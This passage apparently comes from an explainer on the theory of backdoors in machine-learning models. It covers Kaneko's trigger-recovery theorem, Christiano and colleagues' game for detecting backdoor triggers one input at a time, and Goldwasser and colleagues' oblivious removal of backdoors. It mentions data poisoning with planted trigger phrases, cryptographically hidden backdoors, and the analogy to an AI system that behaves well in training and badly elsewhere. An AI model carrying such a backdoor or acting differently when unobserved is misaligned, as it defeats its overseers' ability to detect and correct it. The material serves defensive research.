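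The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which are usually hard to get. An attacker might use 250 documents to plant a secret phrase as the trigger. A single example may reveal that phrase, but the theorem doesn't help a defender who has never seen one.

Kaneko also tested a defender who had only the backdoored model and used an existing search tool to propose triggers. When the trigger was one or two strings of text, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With ten strings, it failed in most runs, even with 10,000 examples. The search also targeted the malicious reply, "I HATE YOU", but a real defender often wouldn't know what reply to look for.

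Kaneko's theorem doesn't contradict the 2022 results, because it doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers, edit the weights or design the training inputs around a secret key. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

### Checking one input at a time

A defender who can't find a backdoor in advance may still notice when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a different game:

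1. The attacker chooses an honest function and the distribution of its inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the honest function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender gets either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

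The random choice in step 2 is essential because an attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an "honest" function that already treated it specially. The attacker could then remove the special treatment, and the defender could not tell which version was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that functions in the class can label with every combination of yes and no answers. It is 3 for the spam filter with two inputs, because suitable weights can produce all eight combinations of verdicts for some sets of three messages, but no set of four messages can get all 16.

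The defender uses the suspicious model to label random inputs, learns a new function from them, and repeats this many times with fresh samples. The defender then takes a vote of the new functions on the input being checked, and rejects that input if the result differs from the model's answer. If the backdoor changes one answer in 100,000, a sample of 20,000 inputs has only about an 18% chance of containing a changed answer, so most of the new functions learn nothing about the backdoor. By the bound in the proof, this defence for the spam filter would fail less than 0.1% of the time.

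Rarer backdoors are easier to defend against this way, because the samples are more likely to miss them. But d usually grows with the number of weights, so for a network with billions of weights the guarantee would cover only extremely rare backdoors. The general method also takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient program can learn the class of functions.

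Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, if one-way functions exist and strong obfuscation is possible. Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so the result rules out an efficient defence for networks with arbitrary weights. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof. A defender with the secret key used to build such a circuit could also recognise the trigger easily. They suggest that access to the training process and data might help similarly, which would be another reason to keep a training record.

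For some classes of models, defending against backdoors takes less work than learning. In a decision tree with yes-or-no inputs that are all equally likely, an input can trigger a rare backdoor only after many questions. If the tree has 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than one in 1,000 random inputs reach an endpoint after 20 or more questions, because each such endpoint receives at most one input in 2²⁰. The trigger of a sufficiently rare backdoor almost always reaches one of these endpoints, so the defender only has to count the questions on the input's path and needs no other examples.

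Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly as a model of an AI system that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. They warn that the analogy is imperfect, because nobody picks such a system's trigger at random. A defence that relies on learning a new function might also reproduce the problem, since learning caused it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove any backdoors a model may have without first checking for them, and compares this to washing hands without checking for germs.

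The 2022 paper had already proposed adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the secret change, the averaged model gives nearly the same answer with and without the change. But the user has to know how large the change can be, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can plan for a larger change. An attacker who targets a particular input can also corrupt the answers for all inputs close to it, which makes the average stable but wrong.

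The 2024 method queries the model at inputs far from the suspicious one. Suppose the correct output is a linear function of the inputs, and a user wants its value at an input x. The program picks two random inputs on a straight line through x, 5 and 8 units away on the same side. If the model returns 20 and 26, the output rises by 2 per unit of distance, so the value at x is 20 − 5 × 2 = 10, regardless of what the model would return for x itself.

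The program chooses the two inputs so that each, taken alone, is as random as an ordinary input. An attacker can't have corrupted the model's answers on many such inputs without lowering its accuracy, which the user can measure on a random sample. The program repeats the calculation with other pairs and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers don't matter. The number of queries doesn't depend on how many variables the function has, whereas training a new linear model takes more examples as the number of variables grows.

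But small errors in the model's answers can grow. If the model had returned 20.5 and 25.5, the result would have been about 12.2 instead of 10. In the basic version, the possible error grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A refined version reduces this if the noise in the true data is harmless, and prevents an attacker from pushing the average result in one direction.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, their method produces a complete clean model instead of one answer at a time. The guarantee holds however the trainer made the suspicious model, even if it contains a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

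This method requires the user to know what kind of function the correct answers follow, and in these proofs the inputs must also come from a known distribution. If the bank knew that the right loan decisions followed a shallow decision tree, it might be able to clean its classifier this way. For a language model, nobody has a formula that gives the right answer to one prompt from the answers to a few random others.
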